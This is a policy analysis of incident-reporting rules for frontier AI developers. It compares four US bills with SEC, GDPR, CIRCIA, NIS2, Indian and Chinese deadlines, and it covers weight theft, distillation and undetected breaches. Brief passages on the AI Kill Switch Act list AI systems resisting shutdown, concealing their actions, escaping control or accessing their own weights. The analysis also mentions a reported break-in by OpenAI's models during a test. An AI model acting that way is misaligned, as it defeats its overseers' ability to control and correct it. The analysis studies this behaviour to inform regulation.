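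The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, covers more near misses. It applies to unauthorised access to weights, theft, and any attempted theft that the developer "reasonably assesses had a credible prospect" of success. Another clause covers incidents that were reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as a user's lack of skill or "fortuity". This is a sensible threshold, because there is often little for others to learn when a company's defences worked as intended, but a weakness that went unexploited only by luck may also exist at other companies.

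The same bill also requires developers to report capabilities that could materially speed up serious cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons, even if nothing has gone wrong. These reports may be useful to the government, but they need a different deadline from reports of a breach, because a new capability emerges over weeks of testing and nobody can say exactly which day it appeared.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 25 June that would give developers seven days to report an event, starting when they know or reasonably believe that a reportable event has occurred. The Commerce Department would have to require faster reports where serious harm is imminent or under way. The duty would not apply immediately, because the department would have 180 days to decide which developers the law covers. Fines would run up to $2 million for each day of a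 violation. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced.

Moran is also a sponsor of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include an AI system resisting shutdown, concealing what it is doing, escaping control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The bill covers access to weights only when a system obtains unauthorised access to its own, so a company would not have to report a spy stealing them.

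That omission is understandable, since switching off the developer's servers does not affect a copy in another country. The bill responds to AI agents that misbehave, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) links it to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Yet the bill might not have covered even that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes events inside structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, whereas the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill is before the House Committee on Homeland Security, and Lieu, a California Democrat, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

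Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, S. 4656) has the earliest trigger and reaches the fewest companies. It would apply to companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department, which would write the reporting duty into their contracts. They would have to report theft of weights, unauthorised access, and "credible evidence indicating attempts or material vulnerabilities". The duty would cover incidents relating to any AI model that the contractor develops or provides, not just the copy that the Pentagon uses.

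Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the bill on 2 June, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its deadlines need clarifying. The contractor has 72 hours from discovery to report a theft or credible evidence of a material vulnerability that relates to theft. But another heading gives the contractor seven days to report the discovery of a material vulnerability that could permit "extraction" of a model. A flaw in the security around the weights seems to fall under both. A careful contractor would use the shorter deadline until the department's guidance settled the point.

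| Bill | Who must report | Theft of weights by people | Attempts and near misses | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers, above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, including access alone | No | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Yes, including access alone | Credible attempts, and escapes due to luck | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way |
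| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Operators with $500 million in yearly revenue from a system that cost over $100 million in computing | No | No | 15 days from awareness |
| S. 4656 | Suppliers of frontier models to the Defense Department | Yes, including access alone | Credible attempts and material vulnerabilities | 72 hours from discovery; 7 days for some vulnerabilities and for model behaviour |

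If all four bills had been in force when the hypothetical developer found its silent copy at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. S. 4656 would have set the same deadline if the developer sold its models to the Pentagon. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have allowed until the following Monday, and the Kill Switch Act would have required no report. Three of these bills would therefore close the gap that the state laws leave.

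They differ more over failed thefts. Suppose a security team removes an intruder who has reached a machine next to the one holding the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would not have to report this, because nobody had access to the weights. Under S. 4656, it would. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it would have to report only if the intruder had a credible prospect of getting further, and the company makes that assessment itself, though it would rather not report. The government could challenge an unreasonable assessment, but only if it found out about the intrusion. The FRONTIER Act's rule requires less judgement, so companies have less room to interpret it in their favour, but it doesn't cover intrusions that nearly succeed.

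### What starts the clock

The bills use four phrases to define when the clock starts: facts that support a reasonable belief, knowledge or reasonable belief, awareness, and discovery. Three older rules, none written for AI, show how such phrases work in practice.

Under the rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, a listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company's own decision therefore starts the clock. In the invented theft, the alarm went off on 1 September, but a board that waited for the findings of 20 September and met two days later to decide would not have to disclose anything until the last days of the month.

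The SEC requires a company to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". When it adopted the rule, it gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing the meeting of the committee that has to decide or revising internal procedures to allow more time. It also warned that a company may know enough to judge an incident material before its investigation is complete, for instance when intruders have reached its most important information. For a frontier developer, model weights seem as clear an example of such information as any.

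The SEC's rule is meant to inform investors, so it is a poor template for warning a government. It doesn't apply to privately held developers. It covers only incidents that would matter to shareholders, and a very large company might conclude that the loss of one model wouldn't move its share price much. Disclosure is also public, so it informs the thief. The US attorney general can therefore postpone disclosure that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, for 30 days at first and in extreme cases for up to 120. AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that hackers claimed to have taken customers' call records, and it disclosed the theft 84 days later, on 12 July, after the Justice Department had twice approved a postponement. A confidential report to an agency would not need this exception.

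Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits a company's discretion over reporting. A company responsible for personal data must notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it takes longer, it must explain why. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers a company aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The 72 hours don't run during a short initial investigation, but the board expects the company to start that investigation promptly.

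A slow investigation can stretch this period too, but regulators have ruled that a company should have been aware earlier than it was. Twitter's Irish subsidiary, which was responsible for European users' data, notified the Irish regulator on 8 January 2019 of a fault that had exposed private posts. It said it had learned of the fault only the day before. But its American parent had been investigating since late December, and the parent's lawyers had recognised a likely breach by 3 January. Staff had failed to tell the subsidiary's data protection officer. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January at the latest and fined it €450,000. For frontier developers, a clause about awareness needs to specify whose awareness counts, because each layer of management can add delay if the clock starts only when the chief executive hears.

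The third rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It gives companies 72 hours from when they reasonably believe that a covered incident has occurred. This is a lower standard than the GDPR's, which requires reasonable certainty. In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA explained that a company would usually need a preliminary analysis to form such a belief. It expected technical specialists, not executives, to do this within hours rather than days. In the invented theft, the deadline would probably fall between 4 and 7 September, depending on how much the specialists learned from the alarm of 1 September.

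The duty is still not in force more than four years after Congress passed the act. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until CISA publishes the final text, nobody outside the government can be sure whom the rule covers.

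CIRCIA deserves more attention than it seems to get from people who worry about stolen weights. As proposed, it applies to companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology, and would very probably cover a large AI developer. A covered incident must be "substantial", and a substantial loss of confidentiality is one way to qualify, according to the National Law Review. The theft of an unreleased model's weights would very likely count. If the final rule keeps these terms, developers could have a federal duty to report a silent theft of weights within 72 hours, even before Congress passes any AI bill. The rule would not cover failed attempts, since an incident must actually jeopardise information or an information system.

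In all three rules, the wording matters most for the period between the first alarm and the start of the clock. If a rule bans unreasonable delay, a company can break it by investigating too slowly. A regulator can ask when the alarm went off, who looked at it, and why nobody opened the logs for two weeks. But the ban sets no fixed time limit, so a regulator can apply it only afterwards, by reconstructing the company's timeline, and a company with competent lawyers will give a reason for each day of delay.

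None of the four bills has such a clause for the time between a first alarm and a reportable belief. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this by starting the clock when a developer learns the facts, so a company can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion, though it could still avoid learning the facts. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a lawyer might use the phrase "knows, or reasonably believes" to argue that the company had the evidence but had not yet formed the belief. A court probably wouldn't be persuaded, but the FRONTIER Act's wording avoids the argument.

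A small difference in what a report must contain may matter just as much. S. 4656 requires the contractor to give the date or approximate period of both the incident and its discovery, and the AI Incident Reporting Act requires the date or period of discovery, so the authority can see how long the company took to report. The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, requires only the date of the incident, although the Commerce Department could ask for more by regulation. Without the date of discovery, an official who receives a report in late September about an intrusion in March can't tell whether the company delayed its report or had only recently discovered the intrusion.

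A legislature could also set an outer limit. It might require a report within 72 hours of reasonable belief, and in any case within ten days of the first alarm unless the company has by then ruled out access to the weights. In the hypothetical theft, the authority would have heard by 11 September even if the company still said it wasn't sure. The limit would stop a slow investigation from delaying the report indefinitely, but it would also lead to more reports of false alarms.

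### The price of reporting on suspicion

The extra reports are easy to underestimate, because real intrusions are rare among alarms. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer's security systems raise 10,000 alerts a year and 10 of them are real. The company uses a triage rule, a quick first check that decides which alerts to report. The rule is a good one, which passes 90 per cent of the real alerts and only 1 per cent of the false ones:

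- real alerts reported: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts reported: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- real share of all reports: 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8 per cent

A check that wrongly passes only one false alert in a hundred still produces eleven false reports for every true one, and it misses one of the ten real intrusions each year. A more cautious rule that passed 99 per cent of real alerts and 5 per cent of false ones would produce about 510 reports a year, 400 more than before, and would catch on average 0.9 more real intrusions. Thefts of weights are presumably much rarer than ten a year at any one company, so the ratio of false reports to true ones would be even higher.

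If the company spends three more days on each of the 109 cases and clears 80 of the 100 false ones without dismissing any real one, the authority receives 29 reports, of which 9 are real. The share of reports that are real rises from 8 to 31 per cent. This is the best argument for requiring reasonable belief rather than bare suspicion, and for allowing a few days before the report is due. The risk is that one of the nine intruders may be copying weights during those three days.

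How much false reports matter depends on how many companies send them. At the illustrative rate above of 109 reports each, ten frontier developers would send about 1,090 a year, or three a day, and a modest office could read them all. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. At the same rate, CISA would receive 34 million reports a year. A rule covering that many organisations has to be limited to substantial incidents, but a rule for a handful of AI developers can also cover suspected ones. Legislators who copy the wording of general cybersecurity law for frontier AI may therefore restrict reporting more than they need to.

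Even a weak report can be useful. If two developers each report a puzzling login from the same server, the authority can see that the incidents may be connected. According to MeriTalk, CISA's new voluntary reporting form collects information about intruders' behaviour in standard terms so that the agency can spot such connections. But besides the wasted time, early reports carry a security risk. Many of them describe a possible hole in a developer's defences, so a large collection of them would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

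A reasonable compromise would set different deadlines for different events. Companies would report quickly when they reasonably believe that someone has had unauthorised access to weights. They would report suspicions they can't rule out after a fixed number of days. Near misses could wait for a periodic summary, since nothing was stolen. None of the four bills does exactly this, although S. 4656 comes closest with its separate deadlines.

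### Where distillation fits

For a reporting rule, the distillation campaigns that the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned about in September 2026 are very different events from a theft. Politicians often discuss the two together, though, and a developer can lose some of the same advantage through either.

A firm that distils a model gets an imitation without entering the developer's internal systems. The imitation is usually weaker than the original outside the areas the firm asked about, and the firm has to pay to train it. The developer can limit the loss by closing the firm's accounts, but that does not stop a thief who already has the weights.

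Weight theft and distillation also leave different traces. A theft of weights has a first access and a moment of copying, even if nobody sees them at the time. Distillation looks like heavy use by paying customers. One account that sends ten thousand coding questions may belong to a busy software company, and the pattern becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send similar questions. The day a developer "discovers" this is hard to pin down, so people would argue about when a 72-hour clock began. Developers might also have to file a separate report for every new batch of accounts.

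Most of the bills leave out distillation, intentionally or not. The FRONTIER Act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter adjusted through training, and someone distilling a model sees only its answers. The AI Incident Reporting Act has a broader definition that includes "other internal artifacts" sufficient to substantially reproduce a model, but a model's answers to customers are not internal. The Commerce Department could add distillation by rulemaking if it found a risk of serious harm to national security or public safety. None of the incidents listed in the Kill Switch Act covers distillation.

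S. 4656 is the exception. It covers attempts by a foreign adversary, or someone acting for one, to acquire sensitive information or intellectual property related to an AI model, including through "deceptive means". A campaign run through accounts under false names could be covered if the firm behind it was acting for a foreign government. The contractor would then have 72 hours to report it. Intelligence agencies struggle to determine whether a private Chinese company is acting for the Chinese state, and a developer's security team can hardly be expected to do so in three days.

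Some cases resemble both weight theft and distillation. In 2024, researchers recovered one layer of the weights of two small OpenAI models by querying them through the company's ordinary paid interface. This might count as exfiltration under the FRONTIER Act, even though the researchers obtained only a small part of each model. A definition could deal with such cases by requiring that someone has obtained enough of the weights to run the model or a large part of it.

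For ordinary distillation, a regular summary would suit the authority better than an incident report. Every month or quarter, developers could report how many linked accounts they had closed, which capabilities the users of those accounts had tried to copy, and who seemed to be behind them. The agencies' warning covered campaigns by six firms against several developers, and a pattern of that size is easier to see in pooled figures than in separate urgent notices.

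## How long the deadline should be

Most fixed deadlines that lawmakers have set or proposed for frontier developers run from two to 15 days, though some laws set a 24-hour limit when lives are in imminent danger. General cybersecurity rules can set much shorter deadlines. India allows six hours, and China allows some companies one hour. A short deadline gets the warning to the authority while it can still act, but leaves the company less time to find out what happened. The right length therefore depends on how quickly a warning loses its value and how quickly a company learns something worth reporting.

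### What a delay costs

A simple model helps here. Suppose a warning loses half its value in every period of length *h*. After a delay *t*, the share of its value that remains is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

A warning that helps police freeze a server, or helps another company change its passwords, might lose half its value with every 48 hours of delay after the breached company notices the theft. A warning that helps agencies prepare for misuse of the stolen model might lose half its value every 60 days. Both figures are invented.

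| Report arrives after | Value left if it halves every 48 hours | Value left if it halves every 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 92% | over 99% |
| 24 hours | 71% | 99% |
| 72 hours | 35% | 97% |
| 5 days | 18% | 94% |
| 15 days | under 1% | 84% |

On these numbers, a report filed at California's 15-day deadline is useless for freezing a server but keeps most of its value for preparing against misuse. Cutting the deadline from five days to 24 hours preserves 53 percentage points of the fast-decaying value. Cutting it to six hours preserves another 21, and cutting it to one hour adds only about seven more. For the slow-decaying value, the difference between a 24-hour and a 15-day deadline is only about 15 points.

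The value of a real warning falls less smoothly than this. If a thief needs ten hours to copy the weights, a call in the ninth hour might still keep part of the file from being stolen, but by the eleventh hour the copying is finished. The company could call after that and still meet a 24-hour deadline. This is a good reason to require an immediate call when the copying is still under way, whatever the deadline for everything else.

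### Hours or days

The argument for a deadline of hours is that an authority can do things a company can't, such as get a court order, call the police in another country, or notice that a second developer reported the same server yesterday. But a company can call the FBI or the hosting provider without a law requiring it to, and a well-run one probably would. A very short deadline also doesn't help if nobody at the authority reads the notice until after the weekend.

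Fireworks AI's mistaken early statement about its customers' models is a better argument for requiring corrections than for a longer deadline. People who favour deadlines of days or weeks usually argue first that more time makes reports more accurate, and they can cite this case. But the correction came 34 days after detection, so a 15-day deadline could have produced the same mistake as a 24-hour one.

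The burden on responders is a stronger objection. In the first days of a breach, the few people who understand it are also trying to remove the intruder. The time a report takes them depends mostly on its length. In the earlier illustration, a developer that reported on suspicion filed 109 reports a year. These would take about 27 working days at two hours each, but 218 working days, nearly a full-time job, at two days each. A legislature can avoid most of this burden by keeping the first notice short.

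A 24-hour deadline is also too short for the three days of checking that cleared 80 false alarms in the same illustration. A company could instead report at once and withdraw the report if the alarm turned out to be false. Each developer would then send the authority 80 reports a year that it withdrew within days, which an office overseeing only a few developers could tolerate.

### A proposal for 24 hours

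Ortega proposes that frontier developers notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Ortega defines an incident as any event that weakens one of those claims. The developer would call a line staffed around the clock or send a short form describing the events, their effects and the developer's response so far.

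A 24-hour deadline depends on preparing a written list of claims in advance. A response team may need days and a panel of experts to decide whether an event "could plausibly" threaten national security, but it should need less time if it can compare the event with that list. Ortega concedes that a detailed understanding of the event may be hard to get within a day, and weighs this against the agency's need to start containment.

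The scheme has two gaps. Ortega doesn't settle how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim, so a company could spend a week deciding this before admitting it had discovered an incident. A company could also claim as little as possible so that it has less to report. Ortega suggests preventing this by having the agency review each case before release.

Ortega's proposal deals only with deployed systems, so it does not cover theft of weights, though its trigger would suit theft well. If a developer has argued that a model is safe because its safeguards block dangerous requests, a thief who can remove those safeguards has weakened that claim. The trigger would be harder to apply to an unreleased model, which has no safety case yet, although Ortega notes that developers could write one for internal use.

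Ortega defends the 24-hour limit by comparing it with rules in three other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Airlines must report an accident "immediately". Laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when an organism escapes containment.

These comparisons support fast reporting, but they apply imperfectly to theft, because a thief tries to hide it. An airline knows that its aircraft has crashed, and a technician who drops a flask usually knows it too. When a spy copies weights, the company may have nothing on the first day but a strange login. Counting the 24 hours from discovery removes part of the difficulty, since the time a theft stays hidden doesn't count, but a company often discovers a theft piece by piece.

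One of Ortega's examples also suggests a less uniform system. In 2024, a nuclear utility in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment structure had been inoperable for eight hours, although there was no threat of a meltdown. Ortega cites the utility's licensee event report, a written account that US rules gave it 60 days to submit. Nuclear plants report urgent events quickly by phone and send a careful written report later, while minor events may need only the written report.

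Early reporting does not always lead to quick containment. American officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, but Pennsylvania's governor did not announce a partial evacuation around Three Mile Island until about 56 hours after the accident, even though the state had known about it since the first morning. A faster report would not have helped much, because officials spent the time working out how serious the accident was and deciding what to do.

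### Stolen pathogens and attacks on nuclear sites

Rules about theft and attack are closer comparisons than rules about accidents. The United States keeps a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. A laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of one must immediately notify the federal programme that oversees select agents and the relevant law enforcement agencies. In its first notice, the laboratory names the agent, the room it disappeared from and the police forces it has contacted, and estimates the quantity missing and when it disappeared. The laboratory then submits a full form within seven days.

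The laboratory must report the theft even if it recovers the material. This rule is sensible for weights too, because a thief may have copied them before they were recovered, just as a thief may have grown more of what was in a stolen vial. But a developer can't discover a theft by counting its stock, as a laboratory can, because copying weights leaves the original in place.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has set several deadlines for reporting security events, with shorter ones for greater dangers. A 2023 rule gave nuclear sites 15 minutes to report an attack that was under way or imminent. A 2015 rule on cyberattacks gave plants one hour if the attack had harmed safety, security or emergency functions, and four hours if it could have harmed them. Plants also had four hours to report a suspected attack by someone with authorised access to their computers, and eight hours to report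 signs of spying in preparation for a cyberattack. The more serious events also required a written report within 60 days.

The commission set deadlines in hours even for near misses and suspected insiders. This was practical because it supervises only a few dozen power plants and staffs an operations centre around the clock to take calls. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so a similar arrangement would be feasible, but somebody would have to build and staff the centre.

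### Deadlines in general cybersecurity rules

The general cybersecurity rules cover many more companies. They differ in when the first notice is due, and just as much in what it must contain.

| Rule | First notice | Clock starts | What the first notice must contain | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | 24 hours | Awareness of a significant incident | Whether the company suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected | Assessment at 72 hours; final report a month later |
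| US defence contractor clause | 72 hours | Discovery | Fields listed on the Pentagon's reporting site | Evidence kept for 90 days; access on request |
| India's directions | 6 hours | Noticing the incident or being told of it | Whatever the company knows by then | The rest "within reasonable time" |
| China's measures | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central agencies, 4 for others | Lawyers disagree | Basic facts about the incident and the response | Report after the incident |
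| US select agent rules | Immediately | Discovery of theft or loss | Agent, quantity, time, place, police contacted | Full form within 7 days |

NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, applies to companies in sectors such as energy, transport and cloud computing. The early warning it requires can be only a few lines long, with just enough information for the authority to know about the incident and be able to help, plus the two points in the table where they apply. By 72 hours, the company must give an initial assessment of severity and impact, and any "indicators of compromise", meaning technical traces such as the address of an intruder's server. The final report, due a month after that, covers the likely cause and the remedies. If the incident is still going on by then, the company sends a progress report instead, and submits the final report within a month of dealing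 with the incident.

The directive also requires the authority to reply without undue delay, where possible within 24 hours of receiving the early warning, with initial feedback and, if the company requests it, advice. This gives a company a selfish reason to file early. Whether NIS2 covers a frontier developer depends on the developer's other business. A 2024 Commission regulation counts the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident for cloud providers and some other digital companies, so a developer that also sells cloud computing in Europe might have to send an early warning within 24 hours if someone copied its weights.

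The US defence clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), allows three days but requires more work within them. The contractor must look for compromised computers, accounts and data on the systems the intruder is known to have accessed and on others the intruder may have reached. It must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after reporting, so the Pentagon can examine them. "Compromise" includes cases in which copying "may have occurred", so a contractor can't wait to report until it has proved that files were copied.

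Under the same clause, a contractor can file a report only with a digital certificate that the department has approved. A company that starts applying for one on the day of the breach may use up much of its three days before it can log in. The clause protects defence information, such as technical data for a military contract, so it would usually not cover the weights of a model built for the commercial market.

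India's six-hour deadline applies to nearly every organisation. Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours* notes that organisations previously had to report "within a reasonable time". CERT-In, the national response agency, replaced that standard in its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). The directions list 20 kinds of incident, including unauthorised access to data, targeted scanning of critical systems, and "malicious/suspicious activities" affecting AI systems. Read literally, they would give a developer with systems in India six hours to report almost any unusual event involving its weights.

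The agency then softened the rule without amending the directions. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* lets a company report the information it has and add the rest later. It also applies the six-hour limit only to more serious incidents, including data breaches, large-scale intrusions and incidents that affect human safety. The agency promised to use its penalties, which include up to a year in prison, only against deliberate failures. But the document has no legal force by its own terms, so a cautious company still has to plan to follow the directions as written.

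China's measures took effect on 1 November 2025. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* shows that they apply to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one, which would include Chinese AI developers. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), the deadline depends on who was attacked: operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report any incident above a set threshold, and most other companies have four. The one-hour limit therefore isn't confined to the gravest incidents, although people often describe it that way. For the gravest incidents, the authority that receives a critical infrastructure operator's report has 30 minutes to pass it to the national level, a tighter deadline than almost any other reporting rule sets for officials.

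Lawyers disagree about when a company's reporting deadline in China starts to run. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) counts from when the company becomes aware of the incident, while Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counts from when the incident occurs. Under the second reading, a company that first noticed a theft in the fifth hour would already be late. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) describes an initial report upon discovery, the only version a company could reliably follow.

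### Do short deadlines spoil the reports?

There is little evidence on whether companies given six hours to report a breach write worse reports, or more of them, than companies given 72 hours, and most of it is indirect. Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations* called India's six-hour limit "very onerous" and predicted that companies would often miss it. This was a law firm's forecast, written for clients who would have preferred a longer deadline.

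The number of incidents CERT-In recorded did not rise sharply after the rule took effect in 2022. The Indian government's totals were about 1.40 million for 2021, 1.39 million for 2022 and 1.59 million for 2023. This is weak evidence about company behaviour, because the agency finds many incidents through its own monitoring, and a change in company reporting could easily be too small to notice in totals this large.

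The evidence on over-reporting is slightly better in Britain. A few months after the GDPR's 72-hour rule took effect in 2018, the UK data protection regulator said its phone line for reporting breaches was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after a conversation that the breach didn't need reporting. The three-day limit did lead to unnecessary calls, but the regulator could resolve them over the phone. A regulator that accepted only written forms would have had to process each one.

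Slow reports can also be incomplete. Redscan, a British security company, obtained data on about 180 breaches that businesses had reported in the year before the GDPR applied. The businesses waited an average of three weeks after discovering a breach to report it. Nobody had forced them to hurry, yet 91 per cent of the reports lacked important details such as the impact or the dates. There was no control group, and the slowest companies may have had the most complicated breaches, but the data does undermine the assumption that companies use extra time to make their reports more accurate.

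### How few AI rules set a period at all

Legislators outside the United States and China have mostly not yet addressed how long the deadline should be. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. Of its 105 records on serious incident reporting, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend a duty to report. For the other 78, the researchers looked for a duty and found none.

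Only six of the 27 provisions state a defined period. Two are Indian guidelines with the six-hour limit, and one is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report incidents involving generative AI. The other three are European, and one of them reuses another's schedule. The twenty jurisdictions therefore provide very few independent examples of how long a deadline should be, and averaging them would be meaningless because they cover different events and different kinds of organisation.

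Most of the other provisions use words such as "promptly" or "immediately", leave the period to later rules, or don't mention time. A regulator can still punish an unreasonable delay when no period is stated, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they argue that such a duty can't be breached because the report never becomes late. The more practical weakness is that a security team can't plan around a word like "promptly".

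Few of the 27 provisions set a reporting period, and only slightly more (eight) attach a consequence. Only three do both. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding rule in force that requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The study is a working draft with data to 30 July 2026. The researchers looked for duties triggered by serious harm, so they may have missed a rule that covers only stolen weights.

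### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting, which the EU's code of practice for AI developers also uses, removes much of the conflict between speed and accuracy. Return to the warning that loses half its value every 48 hours, and suppose that its useful content is the address of the server that received the stolen data. Suppose also that the company has a 30 per cent chance of knowing the address after six hours, 70 per cent after 24 hours and 90 per cent after 72. These chances are invented too. If the law requires a single report, its expected value is the chance that it contains the address, multiplied by the value left:

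- at 6 hours: 0.30 × 0.92 ≈ 0.28
- at 24 hours: 0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50
- at 72 hours: 0.90 × 0.35 ≈ 0.32

The best single deadline is 24 hours. Adding a second report at 72 hours also gives the authority the address in the 20 per cent of cases where the company finds it between the two reports. That adds 0.20 × 0.35, or 0.07, for a total of 0.57. Each added report helps because the company passes on every fact in the first report after learning it. But an extra report at six hours raises the total only to about 0.63, and it takes people away from the response when they are most needed.

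This benefit depends on what the law requires at each stage. NIS2 requires indicators of compromise only at 72 hours, and only if the company has them. From the early warning, the authority learns that an incident has happened, but doesn't get the address anyone would need to freeze a server. In the example, an authority that got the address only at 72 hours would be back at 0.32, even though the company had first contacted it two days earlier. For stolen weights, the first notice, which could be given by phone, should include the receiving server's address if the company knows it, and whether the copying is still going on.

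Staged reporting also does little to help a company that doesn't know whether it has had a breach. The company can leave details out of the early warning, but the warning is due only once the company is aware of an incident, and a team that has found one unexplained login may honestly believe it isn't aware of one. A shorter first deadline can make this worse, because a company that must report within 24 hours of becoming aware has more reason to put off finding out.

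Early reports can mislead the people who act on them. If a developer says on the first day that the intruder reached only a test server, officials may move their analysts to another case and overlook a correction that arrives three weeks later. The authority should record which statements are provisional, press the company for further reports, and read them when they arrive. It needs enough staff to do this.

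The NIS2 directive's preamble recognizes that companies often have to report the same incident to several authorities, and it encourages a single entry point. A company that must report a theft in three stages to each of four authorities has to make twelve filings. The preamble also says that reporting must not divert people from handling the incident, which is hard to ensure with that many forms to complete. One short call that counts as notice to every authority would inform them almost as quickly with far less work, provided they agree on who receives it.

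## Breaches that go undetected for months

Fixed reporting deadlines help with long-undetected breaches only after someone finds them, by stopping the company from keeping them quiet. To shorten the time before discovery, a legislature has to make companies search better for breaches or get someone else to warn them.

### How long intruders stay hidden

The most widely quoted figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median in 2015 was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel, a site that collects security news.

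Ransomware probably explains much of the long fall in the median. Criminals who use it lock a company's files and demand payment, so they have to tell the victim that they are there. The company first heard of the breach from the attacker in 14 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, and in 44 per cent of those involving ransomware. A spy who copies model weights has no reason to announce it, so the overall median is a poor guide to how long such a theft would stay hidden.

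| Cases | Dwell time | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant investigations, 2025 | 14 days | Median |
| The company found the breach itself (52% of cases) | 9 days | Median |
| An outsider told the company (34% of cases) | 25 days | Median |
| Espionage | 122 days | Median |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days | Median |
| BRICKSTORM espionage campaign | 393 days | Average |

The split between nine and 25 days comes from CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). Outsiders mostly report breaches that a company has failed to notice, and those would have lasted longer without the warning, so the split doesn't show that outside warnings are slow. The North Korean workers in the table take remote jobs under false identities, so they are insiders as well as intruders.

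The closest comparison to a theft of weights is BRICKSTORM, malware that suspected Chinese spies used to keep secret access to American technology companies, law firms and other businesses. In several cases they copied code from the victim's internal repositories. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the spies remained undetected for an average of 393 days, in a campaign that Mandiant had been investigating since March 2025. A few very long intrusions can pull up an average, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the medians. Even so, 122 days is a more realistic starting assumption than 14 for espionage against a frontier developer, and a year or more is plausible.

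### The breaches missing from the figures

Investigators can measure dwell time, the period an intruder goes undetected, only after they find the intruder. Every sample therefore leaves out the breaches that are still hidden, including the longest ones.

Suppose spies steal from ten developers. Five of the victims find out, after 20, 60, 120, 200 and 400 days, and the other five never do. A researcher who collects the known cases gets a median of 120 days. The median for all ten thefts is more than 400 days, because only half of the victims had found out by then. A larger sample of known cases would not correct the underestimate, because it would still leave out the thefts that victims never discover.

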